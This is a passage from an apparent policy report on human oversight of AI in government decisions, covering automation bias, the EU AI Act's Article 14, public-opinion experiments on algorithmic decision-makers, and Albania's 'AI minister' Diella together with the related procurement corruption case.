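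The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on machines, appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. A single figure for over-reliance is therefore unlikely. The report suggests giving users an accurate idea of how well a system performs, which an agency could do before deploying it.

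### Why officials say they are reluctant

Interviews for the European Commission found that civil servants increasingly see generative AI as a useful assistant but worry about becoming dependent on it and about who controls it. The Roosevelt Institute (2025) cites an October 2023 survey in which mayors reported that 2 per cent of cities were using AI, and a survey a year later in which more than half of senior government workers said they used it regularly. The surveys covered different groups and questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many employees had started using AI without formal approval. People may be happy to use a tool they chose and still object to one their employer imposes.

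Doubts about accuracy are the most public-spirited reason for objecting. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed workers who used the Allegheny tool. The workers relied on it less when they knew something about a family that the model did not. They also pointed out that it predicted events far in the future, whereas they had to decide whether a child was safe now. This was a reasonable objection to what the tool was designed to predict, and more accurate predictions of the same events would not have answered it.

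Loss of discretion is harder to classify. Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin spent time in an American police department and a criminal court for *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021). Police officers and legal professionals there resented predictive tools because they feared losing their skills and being watched more closely by managers. Some dragged their feet, and others made the data less useful. An official may want discretion to treat an unusual case fairly, which protects the public, or to avoid supervision, which protects himself, and will call it professional judgement in either case.

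The same fieldwork gives some evidence that staff worried about their jobs, although they seemed to worry more that their work would become less skilled than that they would be dismissed. That concern is mainly self-interested, but it also matters to the public, because officials who can no longer decide cases without the system cannot review it properly or replace it when it fails. Colorado's officials gave high ratings to a tool that took over a tedious task and left the decision to them.

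Fear of blame can lead officials to follow a machine's advice as well as to reject it. If a hotline worker drops a case with a score of 19 and the child is later injured, the file will show that she ignored a warning. If she investigates a family for no good reason, few people outside the family will ask why. She may therefore follow the score even if she dislikes the system. Kawakami's interviews partly support this, since the workers felt organisational pressure over how they used the tool. Yet De-Arteaga and her colleagues cite evidence that making people answerable to others reduces automation bias. Both effects are possible if it matters what officials must justify. Having to justify the quality of a decision gives them a reason to check the advice, but having to justify each departure from the advice gives them a reason to follow it.

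Liability was the reason elected politicians stated most explicitly in the cases so far. Finnish members of parliament insisted that an identifiable person remain answerable for automated tax decisions. That demand protects citizens, but officials who want somebody else to sign can also use it as an excuse. Otherwise, there is much less evidence about politicians than about their staff. Boston's councillors objected on behalf of angry families whose votes they needed, so it is hard to say how much they acted on principle.

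Asking what would change a person's mind can help separate these motives. Someone who doubts a system's accuracy should become less opposed after a good independent test. If the objection continues after the test but disappears once another official agrees to sign, the concern was probably blame or liability. A self-interested objection can still be correct, as when a worker who fears for her job finds a real fault in the program.

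### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law makes human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess whether people qualify for public benefits, as well as many uses in policing, migration and the courts. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to:

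- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the agency using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most systems that identify people remotely by their face or other bodily features, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

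Article 14 would forbid an arrangement like the one in Australian aged care if the tool counted as AI. The Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it would not have applied to Robodebt or the Finnish tax system.

The article explicitly warns about over-reliance but does not cover officials who override good advice, although evidence from American bail courts suggests that this problem is just as real. It also sets no standard for how many errors the person should catch. A provider could meet much of the duty with clear instructions, a training course and a working override button, all of which the sceptical reviewer in the table would have had.

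The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were not ready. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postpones the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, people in Europe must rely mostly on data protection law and national rules to protect them from a careless review.

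### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green thinks that requiring people to oversee government algorithms may do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require the human contribution to be "meaningful". All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms, but Green argues that the evidence mostly shows they cannot.

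His second and more original argument is that if oversight does not work, a law that requires it makes matters worse, because it lets governments adopt systems they would otherwise have had to defend. When critics say that a risk score is biased, the agency replies that a person makes the final decision, and nobody fixes the score. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, partly because they were free to disregard it. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can also blame the official who failed to notice.

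Green would have institutions oversee the use of algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. It could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved the plan through a democratic process.

The best argument for keeping human review comes from Allegheny County, where workers noticed many faulty scores. Removing those workers would have left some children in danger. Full automation would let a fault in the data affect every family unchecked, though some people favor it because of the evidence that officials override machine advice poorly. Human review also has a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure. An official who has considered a case can be asked to explain it, which is the first thing that accountability requires.

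An institution's approval can also create false confidence, as the ombudsman's report on Robodebt did. An agency willing to mislead an ombudsman could also mislead a public review, and few voters will read a technical justification for a benefits program.

Still, this reply defends human review as one protection among several, and Green objects to treating it as enough. He seems to be right, because the findings differ so much between Allegheny's hotline, the bail courts and the Colorado benefit office that a legislature has no basis for presuming that review will work in a new setting. It would be reasonable to require the agency to prove that it will, as Green suggests. The Colorado trial shows that an ordinary state department can produce this kind of evidence before it adopts a system.

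An agency could also continue the test after adopting a system. Airports check their security staff by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. A benefit office could add old files containing deliberately faulty advice to its officials' work, without letting the results affect any claimant, and count how many errors they catch and how much good advice they reject. These checks would take staff time, which agencies usually buy such systems to save.

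## Surveys and experiments on what the public accepts

The people affected by an official's decision usually have no say in whether a machine helps make it, but they can complain, appeal or vote, and a government may refuse to delegate because it expects them to. Pollsters ask people directly whether they want AI to have a role in some area. Experimenters describe the same decision to different people and change only who or what makes it, which better reveals what people object to.

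### Searching for fraud, but not governing

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,023 American adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, conducted between 9 and 15 June 2025. Respondents said whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in each of ten areas. For "making decisions about how to govern the country", 60 per cent wanted AI to have no role, 23 per cent accepted a small role and 4 per cent a big one.

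The same people were much more open to AI in other government work. Seventy per cent accepted at least a small role for it in searching for fraud in benefit claims, and 61 per cent in identifying suspects in a crime, but only 33 per cent did in selecting jurors. Looking for fraud and naming suspects can seriously harm people, so the danger of a task does not fully explain where respondents rejected AI. They may have assumed that an official would still decide what to do about a suspect, or thought that questions about fraud have right answers in a way that questions about how to run a country do not. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

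The word "role" is also vague. A minister who asks a chatbot to summarise a report has given AI a small role in governing, but many of the 60 per cent probably had a larger role in mind.

General distrust of AI has little to do with government. Among the 57 per cent of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high, the most common reason was that it would weaken human skills and connections (27 per cent). Another 18 per cent mentioned false information, and 17 per cent doubted that people could control it. Someone who worries that AI will weaken human skills may have no view on whether governments should use it to assess taxes.

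Americans have also become more worried. Half were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2025, up from 37 per cent in 2021. In June 2026 the press reported a new Pew survey in which only 16 per cent of Americans thought AI would have a positive impact on society (*Only 16 percent of Americans think AI will have a positive impact*, 2026). Americans seem unusually gloomy, since concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked (Faverio and Kikuchi, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, 2026).

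Growing familiarity with AI has not reassured people everywhere. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey in which people rated how acceptable they would find it for an AI system to make each of a series of decisions. Acceptance fell between the waves. Respondents were told to think of systems in use today and their obvious successors, not Skynet or HAL 9000, so fear of science-fiction machines should not explain the fall.

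Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, asking how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Respondents in all seven countries strongly agreed, most of all in China, Britain and the United States. When they chose between invented sets of rules, they were 12 percentage points more likely to pick one that put safety before innovation than one that put innovation before safety. These respondents want governments to control AI, but they may also want governments to use it.

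### Where people prefer the machine

Some people would rather be governed by AI than by politicians. In a 2019 survey for the Center for the Governance of Change, a quarter of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. The share was 43 per cent in the Netherlands and 19 per cent in Portugal.

Support is higher if politicians keep most of the power. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent of respondents would approve of giving AI 25 per cent of the weight in a decision and politicians 75 per cent. Respondents were willing to give AI more weight on technical questions, but even there they preferred human experts. At least some of them may therefore be drawn to expertise, or just to the absence of politicians, more than to AI itself.

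Few people have acted on such a preference when voting. Attempts to create AI politicians in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan drew press coverage but few votes. Japan's "AI Mayor" received only 516 votes in a 2022 election.

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) asked participants in an online experiment whether they wanted a person or an algorithm to decide how to redistribute earnings among them. Most chose the algorithm, contrary to earlier findings. People have good reason to want an impartial judge when money is divided between strangers, and the participants were not subject to the algorithm's decisions after the experiment.

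### One budget, decided in three ways

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) tested whether the decision-maker matters even when the decision is the same. In April 2019 they gave 572 members of a German research panel a text about how the EU sets its annual budget, with a pie chart of the spending. Everyone saw the same chart and text except for the last paragraph, which described a budget decided by EU politicians, by an AI system alone, or by politicians who passed what the system had suggested.

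Respondents then rated the arrangement on five-point scales. Input legitimacy covered whether people like them could take part in the decision and influence it, and throughput legitimacy covered whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Starke and Lünich split output legitimacy into whether the budget would achieve its stated goals, such as protecting the environment, and whether respondents accepted and agreed with it. The table shows how far each average differed from the politicians' score.

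| | AI decides alone | AI suggests, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Input: influence for people like me | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput: a fair process | −0.35 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Output: reaching the goals | −0.22 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Output: agreeing with the decision | −0.35 | about 0 (not significant) |

Starke and Lünich expected the AI to score higher than the politicians on results, because many people think computers are objective. It scored lower even though the spending was identical, so respondents apparently judged the budget partly by who had made it.

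This may reflect a real gap in the proposal rather than prejudice against machines. The text described a system that would use all available data to deliver optimal results, but it did not define "optimal" or identify who had chosen that objective. A reader could reasonably ask who had decided how much farm subsidies are worth compared with research.

The politicians scored only 1.90 out of 5 for input legitimacy, and the AI alone scored about half a point lower. People who feel that the EU ignores them apparently did not expect to have more say if an AI made the decisions.

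The panel consisted of volunteers who were better educated than the German population and probably more interested in the subject. Some may not have fully absorbed the description. People in the AI-only group rated the politicians' role in the decision at 2.63 out of 5, although the description gave politicians no role. If respondents assumed that politicians were still involved, the experiment may understate how much they would dislike a budget made entirely by AI.

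### How much better the machine has to be

Nobody can measure the accuracy of a budget, so a test of whether accuracy removes the objection needs a decision with countable errors. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, used bail and bank loans. About 9,000 Americans each compared ten pairs of invented decision-makers. In the bail version, respondents saw a table with three figures for each one:

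- the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after the decision-maker had mistakenly released them;
- the percentage of white defendants whom it had wrongly kept in jail;
- the same percentage for minority defendants.

The researchers drew the figures at random, so that human and algorithmic decision-makers performed equally well on average. When respondents chose between a human and an algorithm, they were 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose the human as a judge and 4.3 points more likely to choose the human for loan decisions. Aversion to the algorithm was therefore stronger where a mistake could put someone in jail, although the two versions also differed in other ways, such as the loan version involving a private company rather than a court.

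Better performance could outweigh this preference. Bansak and Paulson estimate that a majority would choose the algorithm if its crime rate was at least 8 percentage points lower than that of an otherwise identical judge, for example 22 per cent rather than 30. That is a large improvement, and judging from studies of real courts, a given tool might not deliver it. No reduction in the gap between white and minority defendants would have been enough on its own to win a majority.

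The averages combine groups with very different preferences. About a third of respondents in the bail version believed that algorithms are both fairer and better at preventing crime in the real world, and they chose the algorithm 56 per cent of the time. The 40 per cent who believed the same about humans chose the human 63 per cent of the time. These beliefs should have mattered little if both groups had fully accepted the figures in the table. Part of the preference for human judges may therefore come from doubt about the evidence, which a government could reduce with a convincing independent test. The rest may come from a wish to have a person decide, which a test would not change.

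People also seem to value accuracy when they compare one algorithm with another. In an experiment reported in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to choose between algorithms that treat everyone by the same rule and less accurate ones that affect different groups more equally. Support for the less accurate algorithms fell sharply as their accuracy got worse.

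So proof of higher accuracy can remove much of the objection, at least on average and for a narrow task where everyone agrees on what counts as an error. Respondents received this proof in a table, but in practice the figures usually come from the agency that wants to use the system. After Robodebt, Australians might reasonably want to know who checked them.

### More trust and less control

A system can also please people with its results and still leave them feeling powerless. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found this among 1,198 people in Britain. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, one about tax, one about welfare benefits and one about assessing the risk of granting bail. Each description came in one of five versions:

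1. Officials do the work, as they do now.
2. AI does the routine part, with benefits such as greater efficiency.
3. AI brings the same benefits, but the state comes to depend on it and loses its own expertise.
4. AI brings the same benefits, but people may be unable to challenge its decisions fully.
5. AI brings the same benefits, but nobody can see properly how it reaches its decisions.

Participants then said how far they agreed with statements about the country, such as "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control".

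Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Both effects appeared in all three areas, so the higher stakes of a bail decision did not cause the unease. Reading about AI and its benefits also lowered the share of people who wanted the state to use more AI, from about 45 per cent among those who had read about officials to 23 per cent. Wuttke and colleagues think the system described had largely satisfied the demand for AI.

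Reading about any one of the three drawbacks had a much bigger effect. Participants' sense of losing control rose to around 5.4, and their trust in government fell below its level in the first version, even though they had just read about the benefits. Between 66 and 71 per cent now wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency encourage governments to use more AI until people notice what they have given up.

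The descriptions of the three drawbacks told people outright that something was wrong, which makes the results less surprising. The experiment also had no version in which human officials had the same faults. People who read that officials make decisions nobody can appeal would presumably lose trust too, so we cannot tell how much of the drop came from AI and how much from the missing appeal. If the faults reduce trust more than the use of AI does, a legislature can address them by keeping trained staff, publishing the rules and guaranteeing an appeal, without having to change how people feel about AI.

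### Approval that changes nothing

Starke and Lünich's results suggest that human review restores much of the acceptance lost when an AI decides alone. When politicians passed the budget that the AI had suggested, respondents found the process about as fair as when politicians decided alone, and they agreed with the decision about as much. The only measure that remained lower was respondents' sense that people like them had any influence.

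In that version, the politicians received a budget from the system and passed it without visibly changing anything. Respondents still accepted it more readily, so they seem to have valued simply having a human with the last word. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and similarly found that people tend to support AI that assists human judgement and to be more sceptical of AI that replaces it.

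The respondents may have been reasonable. A parliament that can reject a budget influences it even when it votes yes, because the people drafting it want it to pass. Voters can also punish the politicians who passed it, but not the software. But respondents had no way to know whether the politicians had read the proposal or would ever reject one.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that laws against "solely" automated decisions give agencies an incentive to add a token human, because any nominal human involvement is technically enough to avoid those laws. If the public also accepts decisions made this way, an agency can satisfy both the law and voters without protecting anyone.

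Neither Starke and Lünich nor Wuttke and colleagues told participants how often the human overruled the machine. A simple experiment could vary this rate. One group could read that an official reviews each refusal of housing benefit and changes one in ten, another that the official changes one in 10,000, and a third only that an official reviews every refusal. If the third group was as satisfied as the first, people would be assuming that the review works. Agencies should then have to publish how often reviewers change decisions, along with the results of tests for missed errors, because a low rate of changes could mean either a careless reviewer or a very good system.

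### Is the government the real problem?

People may object to an AI system because they distrust the government that runs it. Biały and colleagues report that trust in public institutions can serve as a proxy for trust in the AI they use. A plausible reason is that most people have an opinion about the benefits office, for example, but hardly anyone can inspect the model it uses. Biały and colleagues also found that telling people about a system's ethics does little to change their trust in it, which we would expect if people mainly judge whoever provides the information.

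Lundgren and Tallberg, however, found that trust in government did not affect how strongly people wanted AI to be regulated. But they asked about making rules for AI, and a person who distrusts the government might want rules for everyone while doubting that this government would write good ones. Party loyalty seems to affect whether people trust the government to write good rules. The Next Web (2026) cites a Pew survey from March 2025, two months into Donald Trump's second term, in which 54 per cent of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats.

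In Bansak and Paulson's experiment, however, Republicans disliked algorithms most. In the bail version, they were 12.7 percentage points more likely to choose the human judge, compared with 4.5 points for Democrats. The surveys asked different questions at different times, so their results are compatible. They suggest that trusting the government to control AI and wanting AI to make government decisions are separate attitudes.

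Distrust of politicians could also push people towards AI, as the 2019 survey may seem to suggest, but people can evidently distrust politicians without trusting AI. If such distrust were the main cause of support for AI, the AI should have done better than the unpopular EU politicians in Starke and Lünich's experiment, and it did not.

A government's use of AI can also change what people think of the government, as it did for participants in the British experiment after they read a few paragraphs about it. A trusted government may therefore find it easier to introduce an AI system, but it risks losing some of that trust by doing so. Trust in government explains part of the distrust of AI, but nobody has shown that it explains most of it.

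### What people say about a decision they have not received

Almost everyone in these studies judged a hypothetical decision about someone else. Boston's parents answered a survey about school start times calmly, but filled a hall in protest when the district told them their own school's time. The British participants earned 90 pence each for a questionnaire that typically took six and a half minutes. Their answers are useful as first impressions, but someone who has actually lost two months' rent will think about the matter for longer.

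Wuttke and colleagues point out that few citizens have knowingly dealt with AI in a government service, so respondents had to imagine it. In surveys, "AI in government" could mean anything from issuing a traffic fine to sentencing a criminal. Opinions about something so unfamiliar can quickly become more or less favorable as people learn more.

People's opinions of a decision also depend on how it affects them. Most of Chugunova and Luhan's participants chose the algorithm, but after seeing the decisions, participants rated those made by humans more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on how much money they received and on their own ideas of fairness. An automated benefits system would probably be popular among people whose claims it approved, but a minister could not infer from a survey of them what refused claimants think.

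People can also give a principle less weight when it competes with other goals than when they are asked about it directly. When Bansak and Paulson asked respondents in the bail version for their top priority, 26 per cent named fairness between racial groups, more than the 20 per cent who chose avoiding wrongful detention. In respondents' actual choices, however, fairness counted least. They gave about as much weight to closing a 20-point racial gap as to cutting wrongful detention by 3 points in both groups. Respondents had to work out the gap by subtracting one figure in the table from another, but those with more education or who spent longer on the survey did not give it more weight.

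Binding referendums avoid some of these problems but don't show why people voted as they did. In 2020, Californians rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. Opponents had spent roughly $10 million on a campaign that portrayed the assessments as discriminatory, and their main argument in the official voter guide was about bias against minorities and the poor. The campaign therefore emphasized fairness, the consideration that mattered least in the experiment. Perhaps voters care more about fairness after hearing about it for months, or perhaps many wanted to keep cash bail for other reasons.

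### Accepted and legitimate

Social scientists often measure legitimacy by asking people whether they accept a decision. Political philosophers and lawyers use the word to mean that the decision-maker has the right to decide. People can accept decisions that the decision-maker had no right to make. Finns had accepted automated tax assessments for years, mostly without complaint, when an ombudsman found that the assessments had no proper basis in law. Many Australians paid unlawful Robodebt demands for money they did not owe, because they believed the government or were afraid of it.

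*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) grounds the legitimacy of public offices in administrative law, which requires them to act within the law, give reasons, and allow participation and review. An auditor or a court has to establish whether an agency does these things, because a poll can only show whether people think it does, and they may be wrong either way.

A government can also increase acceptance without improving the decision. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's personal experiences of a policy issue and an interactive display shows those experiences next to predictions of who would support the policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display made decisions seem more legitimate and increased trust, even though every participant encountered decisions that went against their preferences.

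Such a display would be valuable if used honestly, because people who lose a vote have to live with the result, and hearing why others wanted it gives them a reason that a percentage does not. But the display gave the losers no more power over the decision, and a government could use the same method to make people content with a policy that had ignored them. We could object to that even if people accepted the policy, because legitimacy requires more than acceptance.

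Estlund's test is whether a claim to rule is acceptable to reasonable people, which depends on the arguments for that claim. Surveys record what people do accept, sometimes for bad reasons such as not having heard about a system's errors, but they can still provide evidence relevant to the test. If most people in several countries object that they could not challenge a machine's decision, they are unlikely to all be unreasonable, and a defender of the system needs a better reply than its error rate.

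Public rejection of an automated system does not settle whether to use it, either. Courts protect unpopular defendants, and central banks raise interest rates against the wishes of most borrowers. A legislature may likewise approve an automated system that most voters dislike, for example because it has good evidence that officials refuse more valid claims than the system does. Voters can then remove the legislators who approved it, which they could not do if an agency had introduced the system without asking the legislature.

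## AI systems given a place in cabinet: Albania and the United Arab Emirates

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and take charge of public tenders, in which firms compete for government contracts. He promised that this would end corruption in tenders. More than a year later Diella was still a chatbot on a government website, and there was no sign that any AI system had decided a tender in Albania.

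Three months before Rama's announcement, the United Arab Emirates announced a less dramatic plan for a national AI system to advise its cabinet from January 2026. Albania's opposition, constitutional court and prosecutors can challenge its government, while the UAE has no elected parliament that can stop its government.

### From chatbot to minister

Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and corruption is one of the main obstacles. Brojka's *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (2026), a paper for European Movement Albania, cites figures showing that prosecutors have pursued 30 former senior officials over corruption and courts have convicted ten. A promise of public tenders free of corruption therefore had obvious appeal.

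Diella, whose name means "sun", started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the portal for state services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. The government's account, reproduced in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, reports 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 portal documents carrying Diella's digital seal. Sealing documents is the closest Diella has come to performing official acts, but it is very different from choosing between bids for a motorway.

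Rama presented his new cabinet on 11 September. He described Diella as a member "who is not present physically but has been created virtually", CP24's *Albania’s prime minister appoints an AI-generated ‘minister’ to tackle corruption* (2025) reported. He said public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". But when President Bajram Begaj approved the cabinet on 15 September, its 16 members did not include Diella, according to the German broadcaster DW.

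Parliament met on 18 September to debate the government's programme. Rama argued that the president had made him responsible for Diella, and gave the avatar his own speaking time (Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*). He played a recorded video of a woman in traditional dress. The script, quoted in Channels TV's *‘I’m Not Here To Replace People,’ Albania’s AI Minister Speaks To Parliament*, described the avatar as "not here to replace people, but to help them". Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

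Parliament approved the government the same day. The confidence vote covered Rama's whole government and programme, so members of his Socialist Party could not reject Diella without rejecting everything else as well.

The woman in the video was based on the actor Anila Bisha. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reports that Bisha signed a contract in December 2024 letting the government use her face and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year. She was at home when she saw herself presented as a minister, and she says nobody had told her about the cabinet role. She sued the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and the company that helped produce the avatar, asking for €1 million in damages and a temporary ban on using her likeness. The government says her claim has no basis.

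A law professor told Shehu that the case is mainly about personal data, because Albanian law treats a person's face and voice as personal data and forbids using them beyond the agreed purpose. If he is right, the outcome may depend on whether portraying a minister is a different purpose from portraying a website assistant. The government told the public that Diella had been promoted, so it would find it awkward to argue that the two purposes are the same.

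### What the decrees made Rama responsible for

Two presidential decrees gave Rama responsibility for the "creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, Diella, in the translation that The Independent printed. Decree 331 of 12 September 2025 appointed him as prime minister, and decree 333 of 15 September appointed his ministers. Rama is therefore politically accountable to parliament for Diella, and parliament can dismiss him.

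The decrees are less helpful to a firm that loses a contract because of a faulty score, since they do not specify who would be liable for a particular tender. This may be what El País (Uruguay) means when it reports that nobody was ever named as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. Rama could hardly examine each bid, and the officials running a tender could say they had followed a system the prime minister had taken responsibility for. Finland, by contrast, requires an identifiable official to answer for each part of an automated system.

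A human minister can be held to account in ways that would make no sense for Diella. In February 2026 Albania's Constitutional Court considered the case of a deputy prime minister whom a criminal court had suspended from office during an investigation. According to the summary in the Constitutional Court's *Periodical Bulletin of Decisions* (2026), immunity protects ministers from politically motivated attacks, but a minister who commits a crime must still answer to the authorities and face punishment. A prosecutor who suspected fraud in Diella's output would have to look for a person responsible for it.

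### Thirty-nine members go to court

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the passages about Diella. They argued that only parliament could create a structure of ministerial rank, so the president had exceeded his powers. NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (November 2025) reported that they also accused the governing majority of concentrating power, and that the case would go to a full hearing. Their legal objection would have been much the same if Rama had created a new ministry and chosen a human to run it.

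The court rejected the application by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It did so mainly on two procedural grounds, which Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) sets out:

- The passages were addressed to one person, Rama, and laid down no general rule. The court can review general rules in the abstract, but not an individual appointment.
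- A dispute over whether the president had taken someone else's powers could come before the court, but these members could not bring it, because they had not identified a power of their own that he had taken.

The second ground leaves a gap in elected oversight, because any power the president took would have belonged to parliament as a whole, where Rama's supporters have a majority and little reason to complain. The opposition did win a case about its own rights in February 2026, when the court unanimously struck down changes to parliament's rules. The majority had rushed the changes through on 16 September 2025, two days before Diella's speech, and opposition members had first seen the text on the day of the vote.

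The judges also described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and found nothing in the decrees that made it a member of the cabinet. Because the court did not accept Rama's description of Diella, the rules on who may become a minister did not apply, and he won the case.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports their view that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that the government could not excuse presenting Diella as a minister by calling it a question of image. I find their account of what went wrong persuasive. If officials and the public believe a minister has approved a tender, they may be slower to question it, whatever the decree says. The majority could reply that a court should strike down only legal acts,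 and that a misleading title creates no power.

The majority went on to set conditions for any public use of AI:

- A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official or public body.
- The use of AI needs a clear legal basis, especially where it may affect people's rights.
- Institutions must provide human oversight, protect personal data, prevent discrimination and be able to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data.
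- The body or official with the legal power always remains responsible.

Under these conditions, whoever the procurement law puts in charge of awarding a contract would probably answer for a faulty tender, even if that person had only followed the system's advice. But the court had no working procurement system to examine, so nobody has yet had to apply the conditions to a real refusal. One judge agreed with the result but thought his colleagues should have stopped after finding that the decrees contained no general rule. He worried that ruling on questions the applicants had not asked might prevent others from bringing those questions to court later.

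### What the law permits and what had happened by late 2026

Albania amended its public procurement law in 2024, before Diella existed. According to Brojka, the amendments let the authorities use AI to:

- help draft requests for proposals;
- support electronic auctions and the dynamic purchasing system, an electronic scheme that suppliers can join at any time;
- help run the complaints system, by automatically freezing a tender when a firm complains and unfreezing it after the response;
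- monitor whether contractors do what they promised.

The list does not include choosing the winner of a tender, although Brojka calls the amendments permissive and unspecific, so a government might try to interpret them as allowing it. Freezing a tender comes closest to an automated decision, and even that could matter a good deal to a firm with workers waiting to start.

Brojka also found that the amendments do not say how the authorities will buy and monitor an AI system or which institution will be liable when something goes wrong. She asked AKSHI about this but had received no reply when her paper came out in May 2026. Albania had no approved AI strategy, only a draft from August 2025. As a candidate for EU membership, it was not yet bound by the AI Act and its rules on human oversight.

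Brojka understood that AKSHI would buy an AI system other than Diella to handle procurement. She described the announcements about Diella as political communication bordering on public relations. If she is right, Diella held a title for work that another system was supposed to do.

Later reports support her. In September 2026 El País (Uruguay) relayed an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, in which Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, said the project was still in development. Officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. On 17 November, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reported that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella in public procurement. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated page from the government's press service, the Media and Information Agency,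 reports that the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement in the autumn of the following year, which means 2027 at the latest.

Rama's description of the project had changed by then. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and that anyone with concerns could follow it and check it by hand. He expected losing firms to go through every page at first and hoped they would eventually accept that they had deserved to lose. This is a far more sensible plan than relying on an incorruptible minister, because it gives firms a reason to trust the results even if they don't trust Rama. It also means that people will have to be able to do the work themselves, or at least follow it closely enough to notice a mistake.

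We can't say whether Diella makes better decisions about tenders than officials do, since there are no decisions to compare. The people who objected in 2025 were reacting to its title, the promise made about it and the government responsible for both, not to a bad result.

### The agency that built Diella

In December 2025 Albania's special court for corruption and organised crime put senior AKSHI officials under house arrest or other restrictions. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, some paid in cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. The suspects include the agency's director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that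 the investigation was continuing and that none of the suspects had been indicted.

The case shows that the body in charge of Diella's code and data, which was also expected to buy the procurement system, may have had corrupt leaders when Rama made his promise. The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development, and nobody has found signs that anyone used the platform for fraud.

Part of the investigation concerns Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur whose company had challenged more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. In August 2025, the month before Diella joined the cabinet, men using a car with a police siren seized him. He said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors suspect the group that profited from the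 tenders of organising the kidnapping.

A program that scored bids fairly would not have protected him. Automatically freezing a tender when a firm complains would not have protected him either, because the tender would restart once a frightened owner withdrew the complaint.

### Bribing the people around the machine

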